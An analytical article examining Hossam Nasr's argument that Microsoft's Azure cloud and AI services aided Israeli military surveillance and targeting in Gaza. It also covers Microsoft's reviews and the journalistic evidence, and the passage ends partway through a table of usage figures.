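# Hossam Nasr's case that Microsoft's cloud and AI services aid Israeli military operations

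## Who Hossam Nasr is and what he argues

Hossam Nasr is a software engineer and activist who grew up in Egypt and graduated from Harvard in 2021. He worked at Microsoft for three years before the company fired him in October 2024. He co-founded No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign of current and former Microsoft workers who want the company to end all its ties with the Israeli military. Nasr argues that selling cloud storage, computing and AI to that military has made Microsoft complicit in the killing and surveillance of Palestinians. He calls the war in Gaza, which began after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, a genocide. Israel rejects the charge and says it is fighting in self-defence.

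Azure, the product in the campaign's name, is Microsoft's cloud platform. Customers rent storage and computing power in Microsoft's data centres, can add AI services such as transcription, translation or OpenAI's language models, and build their own systems with them. In its public statements, Microsoft names the Israel Ministry of Defense as the customer. The military unit at the centre of the dispute is Unit 8200, which intercepts communications and is roughly the Israeli counterpart of the US National Security Agency.

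### From employee to organizer

Nasr interned at Microsoft as a student and took his first job there, working on Azure. In late 2024 he told the journalist Chris Hedges that his first clash with the company came in 2022, after Microsoft had stopped selling to Russia over the invasion of Ukraine. On an internal forum for questions to executives, he praised that decision and asked when Microsoft chose to apply its human rights policies, citing Israel's killing of Palestinian civilians in 2021 among several cases where it had not. By his account, the human resources department questioned him for two hours and later found no violation. Microsoft investigated him again after he wrote in a comment that Palestinians would attain freedom "from the Jordan River to the Mediterranean Sea", with or without his colleagues' sympathy. That investigation lasted three months and, he said, cost him his bonus,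 stock awards and raise. Nasr is the only source for these details.

After October 2023, Nasr wrote to managers and executives to object that company messages mourned Israelis and barely mentioned Palestinians. In The Real News Network's *The biggest labor story in the US right now*, a panel discussion among fired Microsoft workers, he recalled that he soon gave up on the "so-called proper channels". He and some colleagues first organized under the name No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign that Google and Amazon workers had started against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. They researched Microsoft's dealings with Israel, published the results as "Marriage Made in Hell", and launched No Azure for Apartheid in May 2024 with a petition to the company.

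The petition has four demands, which No Azure for Apartheid repeated in *Microsoft: End Complicity in Apartheid and Genocide* after Microsoft fired Nasr. The group wants Microsoft to end all Azure contracts with the Israeli military and government; disclose its ties to both and submit to an independent audit; publicly endorse a ceasefire; and protect employees who speak up for Palestinians. By Nasr's count, more than 2,100 Microsoft workers had signed the petition by September 2025.

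On 24 October 2024 Nasr and Abdo Mohamed, a data scientist, held an unauthorized lunchtime vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington. O'Brien (2024) reported in the Associated Press (AP) article *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* that the company dismissed both men by telephone that night. Microsoft said only that it had "ended the employment of some individuals in accordance with internal policy". GeekWire reporter Todd Bishop wrote in *Inside the Microsoft protests* that the company later described the offence as a breach of rules against workplace disruption. The two men compared their event to the charity drives that Microsoft lets employees run, but Nasr also told the AP that he had meant to draw attention to "Microsoft's complicity in the genocide".

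### The argument

Put in order, the case that Nasr has made in interviews and speeches comes to this:

1. The Israeli military collects Palestinians' communications in bulk, stores them on Azure, and uses Microsoft's AI to transcribe and translate them.
2. The military passes this material to targeting systems, software that proposes people or places to strike, and so uses it to decide whom to kill.
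3. The campaign in Gaza is a genocide.
4. A supplier who sees evidence that a customer is killing with its products, and keeps selling them, is complicit in the killing.
5. Microsoft has seen such evidence and has kept selling. It must therefore end every contract with the Israeli military.

Nasr made the factual part of his case most fully in Democracy Now!'s *After Protests, Microsoft Cuts Off Israel's Access to Cloud Services* (2025). He said that intercepted phone calls were stored on Microsoft's servers, transcribed and translated, and then fed into systems "which then determine actually which people to kill in Gaza". He also mentioned reports that the military had searched the stored data for grounds to justify killings in the West Bank after they had happened.

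Most of this evidence concerns intelligence work, but Nasr's conclusion covers the whole military. To support that broader conclusion, he pointed to reporting that Microsoft also sells to air, naval and ground units and to the offices that run the population registry for Gaza. He said Unit 8200 might be the most intrusive of Microsoft's military customers but is "probably not the most deadly".

Nasr's second argument is that no sale of technology to an army "plausibly accused of genocide" could be ethical. This argument does not depend on the path from phone call to air strike. He made it in reply to Microsoft's announcement in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. *Microsoft Fires Employee Who Disrupted CEO's Keynote to Protest Alleged Gaza Complicity* (Kurko, 2025) quotes the remark from Nasr's GeekWire interview. He repeated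 the point outside Microsoft's Ignite conference that November, in The Real News Network's *Microsoft workers refuse to be complicit in the genocide* (2025), adding that the military's leaders are "wanted for war crimes and crimes against humanity".

If investigators showed that no Azure data had ever reached a targeting system, the long argument would fail but the short one would not. The short argument also requires only a plausible accusation of genocide, while the long one depends on the claim that a genocide is taking place. But to make the short argument, Nasr has to defend a much stricter moral rule, which forbids selling email software to an army plausibly accused of genocide as firmly as selling it a targeting system. Many people who would condemn selling the targeting system would hesitate to condemn selling the email software.

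Nasr also appeals to Microsoft's record and its own rules. The company has cut off customers on principle before, when it divested from apartheid South Africa in 1986 and left the Russian market in 2022. In an interview with Arria (2025), *Meet the fired Microsoft employees challenging the company's complicity*, he called the Israeli contracts "a blatant violation of Microsoft's own policies", because the company's AI rules restrict uses that harm people. This charge of inconsistency can persuade someone who has no settled view on genocide, but only if the harmful use really took place.

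### How the case changed as evidence appeared

When Nasr spoke to Hedges in late 2024, he described Lavender, Gospel and "Where's Daddy", Israeli systems that journalists had already linked to choosing and tracking targets. He cited a video in which, he said, an Israeli colonel described treating commercial clouds as a weapons platform. He concluded that Google, Amazon and Microsoft were all "deeply critical to that infrastructure", because the military lacked the capacity to store and process so much data by itself. He could say little about Microsoft in particular, and mentioned no Azure contract, no military unit that used Azure and no quantity of data. He had good grounds for saying that the military used AI to find targets and that it rented commercial clouds, but he was inferring from those two claims that Microsoft's products had a part in the targeting.

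In early 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Drop Site News published leaked documents on the Israeli military's use of Azure, and the AP reported that the military had used commercial AI, including Microsoft's, to select targets. Nasr's claims soon became more specific. Speaking to Arria that spring, he said Microsoft workers had learned the extent of the company's role from all four outlets. He cited 13.6 petabytes (13,600 terabytes) of surveillance data, described translation from Arabic to Hebrew, and said that Azure ran the military's "target bank" and a population registry called Rolling Stone. He did not say which outlet each claim came from.

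He also claimed more in that interview than his argument requires. He said Microsoft itself translates the surveillance data and "feeds that data into AI targeting systems". In September, he said on Democracy Now! that the military feeds in the data, and that the targeting systems run on Microsoft's AI together with "other systems". The later account fits a charge of complicity, which means sharing responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. If Microsoft fed in the data itself, the charge would be the more serious one of taking part in the wrong.

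In August 2025 the Guardian and +972 reported that Unit 8200 kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Within two weeks, Nasr based a speech on that report at a protest camp on the Redmond campus, which The Real News Network recorded on 19 and 20 August. He told the crowd that Microsoft was hosting mass surveillance data that the military used to choose targets in Gaza, enforce what he called apartheid in the West Bank, and "retroactively justify" killings there. He named neither outlet in the speech, but a month later he credited the point about phone calls to "recent reporting". He also spoke of "hundreds of thousands of Palestinian corpses", a claim that lacked such support. Democracy Now!'s *Microsoft Worker Fired for Israel Protest* had put the dead at more than 50,000 that April and warned that this was probably a serious undercount.

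The phone-call report gave Nasr details he had lacked in 2024. It named a unit, identified the kind of data involved, and described a use that was hard to reconcile with Microsoft's terms of service. It also allowed Microsoft to respond narrowly. In September 2025 the company stopped Unit 8200 from using some storage and AI services but left its other military contracts in place.

### The knife-seller

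Nasr welcomed that decision as "unprecedented" and a partial win, but said on Democracy Now! that it fell short. He imagined making knives and selling them to someone, seeing evidence that the buyer was using them to kill children, and responding by refusing to sell one of his knives to one of the buyer's limbs. "That's definitely not enough," he said.

In Nasr's analogy, the knife stands for the storage and AI services that Microsoft withdrew, and the hand for Unit 8200. He wants to show that a partial cut-off is inconsistent. A seller who withholds one knife has accepted that the evidence against the buyer is good enough to act on, and the buyer's other hand serves the same purpose. So Nasr argues that Microsoft cannot accept the evidence against Unit 8200 and still treat the air force as an unrelated client.

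Whether that holds depends on how far an army resembles a single person. Its units share a command and are fighting the same war, which supports Nasr's argument. But they do different work under different contracts, and a company might reasonably find that one unit had broken its terms and another had not. His remarks about air units and the population registry are therefore important, because they are his evidence that other parts of the army also use Microsoft's services to cause harm.

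The knife-seller comparison also doesn't fit everything Microsoft sells. Brad Smith, the company's president, said in August 2025 that the "vast majority" of its work for the Israeli military protects the country's cybersecurity, which is closer to selling the buyer a lock than a knife. To object to that work, Nasr has to rely on his stricter rule against trading with such a customer at all. The seller in the story also learns the truth after the first sales, so the comparison is an argument against further sales but leaves open how much blame attaches to earlier ones.

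Another remark from the same interview is hard to reconcile with what Nasr had told Hedges. The presenter, Amy Goodman, asked about reports that the military was already moving its data to Amazon. Nasr answered that Israel could "flip a switch" and carry on "as if nothing happened", and took this as proof that the whole industry was complicit. That may be so, but if the switch was that easy, Microsoft's withdrawal did little to hinder the military, and his earlier claim that the military depends on American cloud companies holds only for the companies as a group. A seller can still be wrong to supply what a rival would have supplied, but the case for withdrawing then rests on Microsoft's own conduct, and withdrawing is unlikely to save lives unless Amazon and Google do the same.

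### Workers and their labour

Nasr also objects on behalf of the people who build the products. "We did not consent to have our labor be used to facilitate war crimes," he said at Ignite. He told Arria that even arms manufacturers let their employees choose whether to work on military products, but that Azure engineers have no idea where their work ends up. Colleagues overseas had told him that they had to answer support requests from the Israeli military or face consequences, and that the military disguised these requests with false names. Some felt "tricked". At the August encampment, Nasr said that he himself had worked on Azure for three years "not knowing that my labor was being used" to help kill his own people.

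Nasr considers Microsoft complicit because it has seen the evidence and kept selling its services. He says the workers were used without their knowledge and become responsible once someone tells them. That explains why the campaign puts so much effort into mass emails and leaflets, and why it asks engineers to sign a pledge refusing any service to the Israeli military. Julius Shan, another Microsoft engineer at the encampment, extended the argument beyond the work employees do. He said his own work on printing did not contribute directly, but money from the Israeli contracts helped to pay his salary.

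At times Nasr goes further and includes everyone in the United States who works or pays taxes. "We are all active participants," he told The Real News Network's panel. He says this to argue that people who benefit from American power owe some effort to stop the killing, and he accuses only executives of guilt. Taken literally, the statement would make the case against Microsoft less specific, because it applies to every taxpayer as much as to a supplier.

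### Making complicity "untenable"

Nasr told Bishop in a late May 2025 interview that the campaign's aim was "to make it untenable to be complicit in the genocide", not to disrupt. A month earlier, in The New Arab's *Ex-Microsoft employees expose company's role in Gaza genocide* (2025), he had argued that because Microsoft seeks profit, the campaign can succeed only if complicity becomes "more costly than profitable". Consumers add to the cost by joining the boycott of Xbox games, Surface laptops and the Copilot assistant that the Palestinian-led BDS movement called for in April 2025. Workers add to it by resigning, refusing tasks, and turning the company's major events into news about Gaza. Nasr has no faith in moral appeals to executives, and says the campaign began with the decision to stop making them.

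Nasr defends disruption partly as a last resort. In his and Mohamed's account, Microsoft took down the petition's internal links within a day of the launch, ignored or deleted questions to executives, and investigated the people who asked them. One member who called the company's line for reporting human rights concerns reached a voicemail box and could not file a complaint. Nasr also says that a lost job, an arrest or even deportation to Egypt is "a very cheap price to pay" next to what people in Gaza endure. This argument addresses the risks protesters take themselves. It is less of an answer to employees and security staff who bear some of the disruption without having chosen it, and Nasr mainly invites them to join.

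The group's tactics became more disruptive over 2025. In March, Nasr interrupted Smith on stage at a GeekWire event. Other members interrupted speeches at Microsoft's 50th anniversary in April and at its Build conference in May. Bloomberg reported that before Build, the company had asked the FBI for intelligence on the protests and had mentioned Nasr by name. In August, protesters set up the encampment and then held a sit-in at Smith's office, and police arrested Nasr at both. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Protest at Microsoft HQ targets alleged ties to Israeli military operations*, Nasr said they escalated because Microsoft had not responded adequately and because Israel had just killed the Al Jazeera journalist Anas al-Sharif. He sees police and FBI attention as a sign that "you're doing something right", but it is weak evidence, since most companies would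 call the police if protesters occupied an executive's office, whatever their demands.

Nasr told Bishop in May 2025 that the protests would stop immediately if Microsoft terminated its contracts with the Israeli military. In September, however, he said they would stop only when the company had "completely" met all the campaign's demands, which include a public call for a ceasefire and protection for employees' speech.

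Nasr is sure that the campaign's pressure works. In KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026), he called the September cut-off "validation that direct action works, that escalation works", and on Democracy Now! he had called the campaign "the only reason" that Microsoft investigated or acted. The dates support a weaker claim. Microsoft published its first findings on 15 May 2025, four days before the Build keynote that the campaign planned to disrupt, which looks like more than chance. But it announced the second inquiry in August after the phone-call report and before the encampment, so neither the encampment nor the sit-in can have caused it. Nasr himself says that the new reporting had contradicted the May findings and that Microsoft wanted to head off the protests it expected to follow, which implies that neither the reporting nor the protests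 would have been enough alone.

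## Microsoft's answer and how it changed

Microsoft issued four public statements on its position between May 2025 and June 2026. In the first, it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli military had broken Microsoft's rules. Four months later, it cut off some of the services it sold to Unit 8200. In the last statement, it neither repeated nor withdrew its claim that it had found no evidence of harm.

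### The case for the company

Microsoft (2025) called its dealings with the Israel Ministry of Defense a "standard commercial relationship". The ministry buys software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, including translation. Like every customer, it must follow an acceptable use policy and a code of conduct for AI, which require human oversight and restrict harmful uses. Microsoft added that armies usually run surveillance and combat operations on their own software or on products from defence contractors, and that it had supplied nothing of that kind to Israel. Smith said that most of the company's military work there is cyber defence, which also protects Israeli civilians. In the same remarks, broadcast by Democracy Now!, he acknowledged that the military also stored and processed data on Azure.

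On this view, Microsoft sells general-purpose tools, sets limits on their use, and acts when it learns that a customer has crossed them. In the AP report *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University said it was remarkable that a company would dictate terms to a government at war. She compared it to a tank manufacturer telling a country what it may use the tanks for.

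Microsoft said it also gave the Israeli government limited emergency support beyond its standard agreements in the weeks after 7 October 2023, to help rescue the more than 250 hostages Hamas had taken. It said it approved some requests and refused others. But it did not tell the AP what the help consisted of or how it had protected Palestinians' rights. Hostage rescues could be deadly, as in June 2024, when a raid freed four hostages and killed at least 274 Palestinians, though that raid came long after the period Microsoft described, and the AP did not connect the company's help to it.

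Microsoft's last defence is that it cannot read its customers' files. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, his September 2025 message to employees, Smith named two principles: Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and it does not open customers' content in this kind of investigation. A cloud company that searched one government's files after hostile press reports would find it hard to assure a hospital or a newspaper that it would leave theirs alone. But the two principles conflict here if the reporting was right, because the content Microsoft declined to open consisted of other people's private phone calls.

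In May 2025 Microsoft said that its terms of service prohibited using its cloud and AI "in any manner that inflicts harm on individuals or organizations", or in unlawful ways that affect individuals. Taken literally, the first part forbids any role in an air strike, even a lawful strike on a combatant. Biesecker and colleagues read the rule more narrowly, as a ban on unlawful harm. Nasr can prove a breach under the literal reading by showing that Azure contributed to strikes, but under the narrower one he must also show that the strikes were illegal.

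### The Israeli military's defence

The Israeli military has defended its use of AI on different grounds. It declined to answer detailed questions about American products for *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), but it described its targeting procedure. It said analysts use AI to help identify targets, then examine them independently with high-ranking officers, who weigh the military advantage against the collateral damage. The military said the tools produce targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy", and had often helped to minimize civilian casualties.

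If so, a supplier that withdrew its AI might make the bombing less accurate and more deadly. But the military gave no figures to support its claim, and one intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that he had seen faulty machine translation from Arabic cause targeting mistakes. The military says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations.

This defence also differs from Microsoft's. The military says AI helps it find targets and does the job well, while Microsoft said it had no evidence that its products played any part. Both can be true only if the military uses other technology for targeting, or if Microsoft could not see that its products were being used.

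### May 2025: no evidence

On 15 May 2025 Microsoft published an unsigned statement about an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm. Microsoft said that after interviews with dozens of employees and a study of documents, it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no sign that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms.

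In the statement, Microsoft nevertheless confirmed, apparently for the first time in public, that it sold cloud and AI services to the Israeli military. It had declined to comment when the AP asked about the Israeli contracts in February. Microsoft also conceded in the statement that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

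Biesecker and colleagues reported that Microsoft did not name the outside firm, publish its report, or tell them whether either inquiry had consulted the Israeli military. Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed "a little bit of transparency" but found it hard to reconcile the statement with events in Gaza. Nasr called the statement a "PR stunt".

Nasr's more substantial reply appeared in eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?*. He said Microsoft was claiming that its technology harmed nobody while admitting that it lacked insight into how customers used it. He overstated both the claim and the admission. Microsoft had said that it found no evidence of harm, and the use it admitted it couldn't see was on private servers and rival clouds, not Azure. But Nasr was right that the finding was weak, and stronger support for his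 point emerged after he made it in May. Smith wrote that September that The Guardian had sources with information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments", so Microsoft lacked full insight into Azure too.

Nasr also objected to the choice of investigator, saying on Democracy Now!, "They've investigated themselves and found no wrongdoing." Microsoft did hire the outside firm, but it also hired the lawyers who later found evidence against its customer, so the choice of investigator cannot by itself explain the result in May.

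Nasr thought Microsoft had chosen the date to weaken the protests at Build. Convenient timing is not evidence that the findings were wrong, but the next two statements cast doubt on them.

### August and September 2025: the second review and the cut-off

On 15 August, nine days after The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing intercepted calls on Azure, Microsoft opened a second review under the law firm Covington and Burling. It acknowledged that the newspaper had raised "additional and precise allegations" and promised to publish the factual findings. It also said that its standard terms prohibited storing phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians, so it would be hard for the company not to act if the allegation proved true.

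Smith reported the first results on 25 September. The review had found evidence for "elements" of The Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services. Smith did not name Unit 8200, mention air strikes, list the disabled services, or say which elements remained unsupported. He presented the cut-off as a way to ensure compliance with Microsoft's terms but did not explicitly say that the ministry had broken them.

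Smith told employees that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and that, like any company, it decides what to sell and to whom. He may have meant to lower expectations, but his statement supports Nasr's case. A company that can choose its customers can stop serving one without a court ruling, and Microsoft had just acted against a military customer on partial evidence, without opening any files. Customer privacy limited what Microsoft could find out but did not prevent it from withdrawing its services.

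### What the investigators could find

Covington, with technical help from a consulting firm, worked from Microsoft's own business records, which Smith said included financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Such records can show how much storage a customer bought, where the servers were, which AI services it paid for and what Microsoft's staff wrote about the work, but not what a recording contains, who searched for it, or whether an officer used the transcript to choose a target. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) identified the main gap in the review as its failure to establish what exactly the military stored on Azure and how it used the material.

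The method is therefore much better at supporting an allegation than at refuting one. Heavy use of storage in the Netherlands, alongside AI services, fits the account of a large archive of calls. But a failure to find evidence of harm is only weak evidence that there was none. Even if officers had planned a strike using a transcript stored on Azure, Microsoft's invoices would look the same, and its emails would mention the strike only if an employee had known about it and written it down.

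The two reviews support this. When the first cleared the ministry, the archive had been on Azure for about three years, according to The Guardian. The second found supporting evidence within six weeks, once journalists had told the investigators what to look for.

Interviews have a different weakness, because they depend on candour. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an article from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". This would explain the failure well, but it is better treated as a hypothesis, because the article presents concealment by staff in Israel only as a possibility that executives had to confront.

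The ministry could have settled some of these questions by opening the files itself. Microsoft later said it had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. Microsoft did not say how the ministry responded.

### June 2026: the final summary

Microsoft published its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* on 4 June 2026 and considered the matter closed. Covington had finished its work after the September announcement, and its factual findings "remain the same". Much of the text repeats the May 2025 statement, including the passages on the standard commercial relationship, national cyber defence and aid to the hostages, the last of which is now in a footnote.

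Microsoft dropped the sentence reporting no evidence of harm and its earlier statement that it believed it had honoured its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza. It mentioned the first review but not its result. It also described its terms differently, saying they prohibit "certain uses" and giving mass surveillance as the example, with no mention of harm to individuals. This change in description does not prove that the rules themselves changed.

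Microsoft may have left out the sentence on harm because Covington's task was to examine the phone-call allegations. But the company introduced the summary as a final update on concerns about the ministry's use of its technology in the Gaza conflict, and the most serious of those concerns was that the technology had helped to kill people. Readers cannot tell whether Microsoft still stands by its May 2025 finding, and the omission is not an admission that the finding was false.

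Microsoft also announced five follow-up steps:

1. Strengthen the human rights checks it makes before signing national security contracts.
2. Review how it oversees security clearances in certain countries outside the United States.
3. Review its policies on acceptable use and national security periodically, including when events or the scope of a project change.
4. Give employees clearer guidance on those policies and on when to raise a question.
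5. Give employees more ways to report concerns about how the company develops or deploys its technology.

The second step is the most revealing. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) explains that it concerns employees with clearances from foreign governments, who may know things about a customer that they cannot tell their own managers. Two of the other steps were not new, and in Microsoft's *Additional Proxy Materials* (2025), filed the previous November, Smith had already told staff about stronger checks before contracts and an anonymous reporting channel, "Trusted Technology Review".

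A month before the summary, EFF and four other organizations had asked Microsoft to release the findings of its investigation. EFF also complained that the company had never said exactly which services it had suspended, and the summary did not identify them either. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) argues that Microsoft broke its promise to share the factual findings. The group objects that the company did not say whether the military had used surveillance data to choose targets, and set no deadlines for its reforms. Its complaint that Microsoft did not explain the method is slightly overstated, since the company said that investigators used business data, not customer content. The findings, however, take up only a few sentences.

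Microsoft's board opposed a shareholder proposal for a further report on the company's human rights checks. According to The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025), the board considered the report unnecessary because third parties already evaluated those checks. The proposal failed in December 2025 with just over 26 per cent support, and shareholders are due to vote on a similar one on 8 December 2026.

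No Azure for Apartheid dismissed the whole summary. HG (2026) used the word "sham" in *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft ‘sham’ investigation*, an article on the British news site The Canary, but the group's own phrase was "no meaningful update". That phrase is fair about the findings, which Microsoft itself said had not changed. The group also pointed out that the company mentioned only the Netherlands, although reports had placed some of the military's data in Ireland. The group was wrong to say that Microsoft had cut "a single service", since Smith had announced the end of several. It also accused Microsoft of colluding with the military to move the intercepted calls to a data centre in Israel, but the statement HG quoted gives no evidence for this.

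Better disclosure would not have satisfied the group, which said there was "no moral, legal, or compliant way" to work with a military it calls genocidal. This is also Nasr's short argument.

### Who changed Microsoft's mind

Nasr attributes the reversal to organizing. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose reporting had "helped inform" the review, and did not mention the protests. IHRB agrees with Smith, crediting outside journalism and the legal review that followed rather than criticism from staff.

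The sequence of events suggests that journalism was the immediate cause of Microsoft's decision to cut off services. When The Guardian's report appeared, the campaign had been petitioning and protesting for more than a year and had obtained only a review that cleared the company. Microsoft opened a new inquiry nine days after the report and cut off services seven weeks after it. Although protesters could make the Israeli contracts embarrassing, they could not tell Covington which storage to examine.

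But reporting had not been enough by itself either. The AP published its investigation in February 2025, and Microsoft issued no public findings until May. The company said then that it was responding to concerns from employees and the public about media reports, which gives some credit to both the workers and the reporters. The AP's investigation also drew on internal documents and interviews with company employees, so the two groups' efforts were not entirely separate.

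IHRB adds another motive, which neither Nasr nor Smith mentioned. Some of the military's data was stored in Europe, where privacy law is strict, and the institute says the legal risk alarmed the company. That would help to explain why Microsoft acted on the storage of phone calls but not on the question of air strikes.

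## Whether Microsoft's technology was used for surveillance and air strikes

Nasr's argument linking Microsoft's technology to air strikes depends on a sequence of seven steps. The Israeli military intercepts a phone call, stores it on Azure, transcribes and translates it with Microsoft's AI, searches the text, and compares the results with the output of a targeting system. Officers then approve a strike, and the air force carries it out. The evidence is good for the early steps but gradually weakens until it rests on the accounts of a handful of anonymous intelligence officers.

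Almost all of the evidence comes from three investigations. In January 2025 Davies and Abraham's *Revealed* (2025), published by The Guardian with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, drew on leaked records from Israel's defence ministry and Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. In February the Associated Press' *Concern grows as Israel uses US-made AI models during war* combined internal company data with interviews with six current and former members of the Israeli army and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. In August The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* (2025), another joint project with +972 and Local Call, used leaked Microsoft files and 11 sources in the company and in Israeli military intelligence to describe the phone-call archive. Most of these people are anonymous, so a combined total may count some of them twice if they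 spoke to both the AP and The Guardian.

### Interception and storage

Israel controls the telecommunications infrastructure in the Palestinian territories and has long listened in on calls there, so it does not need Microsoft to intercept them. In its reply to the August investigation, the Israeli military did not deny listening in, and said that it acts in accordance with international law to counter terrorism.

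According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the Israeli military's Unit 8200 had room on its own servers for the calls of tens of thousands of people it had marked as suspects. From 2022, Azure let it keep the calls of millions of people. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that recordings usually stay in the cloud for about a month, and longer if the unit wants them. Officers can therefore listen to calls that a person made weeks before anyone suspected them.

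Storage is the best documented step. The leaked files indicate that in July 2025 Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland. Microsoft later confirmed that the defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands. The Israeli military told +972 Magazine after publication that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data, which is very hard to reconcile with Microsoft's findings.

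Microsoft has not confirmed that the data consisted of phone calls. The evidence that it did is the sources' testimony and leaked documents suggesting that Microsoft's engineers expected raw intelligence, including audio files.

The Guardian described the 11,500 terabytes as equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. It is easy to read that as a count of recorded conversations, but a short calculation suggests otherwise:

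11,500 terabytes ÷ 200 million hours = 57.5 megabytes an hour, or about 128 kilobits a second

That is a common rate for compressed audio such as MP3 files, so the figure in hours looks like a conversion of the total storage that assumes all of it was audio at that rate. The real number could be higher, because a standard digital phone line needs only 64 kilobits a second and mobile networks compress speech much further. It could also be far lower, because some of the data may be text or images, or belong to other military units. Both outlets acknowledged that they could not tell how much of the data was Unit 8200's.

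A later Guardian report, a version of which ran in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, narrows the range a little. It cites several sources who put the call archive itself at up to 8,000 terabytes, or about 70 per cent of the Dutch total, although this estimate comes from the sources' accounts rather than the files.

Officers in the unit remembered "a million calls an hour" as an internal mantra, and +972 called it the project's goal, so it isn't a count of calls collected. The rate is at least physically possible. The unit would collect 720 million calls in 30 days, and 8,000 terabytes would hold them all at 128 kilobits a second if the average call lasted less than about eleven and a half minutes. But nobody has published how many calls the unit actually kept.

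The Guardian's sources said the unit's leaders shared Nasr's view that the military could not store so much data by itself. But one source told +972 that buying servers and processors would have been much cheaper than moving the data to Microsoft. If so, the military's commanders chose to depend on Azure and could have built the archive without it, perhaps more slowly.

More recent evidence concerns Al-Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must install to get Israeli travel permits. Permit holders have to prove with a selfie and their phone's location that they have returned to the West Bank. On 7 December 2026 two campaign groups, The Rights Forum and Ekō, asked the Dutch privacy regulator to act against Microsoft over the app, using material from a whistleblower inside the company. According to the Dutch opinion site Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse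 Microsoft-servers*, Amnesty International examined the material and confirmed that important functions of the app run on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands. Nimrod Adam, a technologist at Amnesty, supported that finding under his own name, which is rare in this dispute. The groups also claim that the app passes personal data to Israeli intelligence, but Amnesty did not confirm this. The evidence doesn't concern air strikes, but it suggests that Azure hosted other surveillance of Palestinians besides the phone-call archive.

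### Transcription and translation

An Israeli intelligence officer who works with the systems told Mednick and colleagues that the military uses Azure to compile phone calls, texts and audio messages from mass surveillance, which it transcribes and translates. This leaves open whether Microsoft's software does the transcribing, but purchase records make it likely. +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* reported that translation made up about half of the AI services the defence ministry bought from Microsoft in the first year of the war, and OpenAI's GPT-4 about a quarter. The ministry also bought a speech-to-text tool. Microsoft says it supplies the ministry with language translation.

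No one has published a record of Microsoft's translator being used on the archived calls. About a third of the AI purchases were for "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to the internet or public networks. +972 Magazine reasonably took this as a sign of intelligence or combat work, since few armies isolate routine systems such as payroll in this way. But software on an isolated network in Israel cannot read a recording in a Dutch data centre unless someone builds a private link or copies the file across, so those purchases may have served some other intelligence task.

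The AP also reported that one intelligence officer said he had seen targeting errors that relied on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The military requires an Arabic-speaking officer to review any translated call that helps to identify a target. But officers said a person's profile shows only the time of each intercepted call and the names and numbers of the speakers. Hearing the recording or opening the transcript takes an extra step, which an officer in a hurry can skip.

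The AP also noted that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, sometimes invents text that nobody spoke, including violent rhetoric, which would be alarming in an intelligence file. But the company data did not show which OpenAI models the military used, so there is no evidence that Whisper produced any of these errors. The officer also did not say whose translator had failed. His account still helps Nasr's case because it implies that translated intercepts reach the people who choose targets, since a bad translation could not otherwise cause a targeting mistake.

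### What the usage figures measure

The AP found that in March 2024 the Israeli military used Microsoft and OpenAI's AI nearly 200 times as much as before the war, which is the most quoted number in the dispute. Davies and Abraham found a 64-fold increase for the same month. *The Israeli military is one of Microsoft's top AI customers* (Grim and Ahmed, 2025) gives further figures from the leaked records, which the writers' outlet, Drop Site News, had obtained and shared.

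| What the reporters measured | Increase | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI, March 2024 | Nearly 200 times the earlier level | Before the week leading up to 7 October 2023 | AP |
| Use of Azure's machine learning tools, March 2024 | 64 times the earlier level | September 2023 | Davies and Abraham |
| Use of GPT-4 since October 2023 | 20 times the earlier level | The pre-war period | +972 Magazine |
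| Average monthly use of Azure storage, first six months of the war | 60 per cent | The four months before the war | Davies and Abraham |
| Azure storage, April 2024 | More than 155 per cent | June 2023 | Grim and Ahmed |

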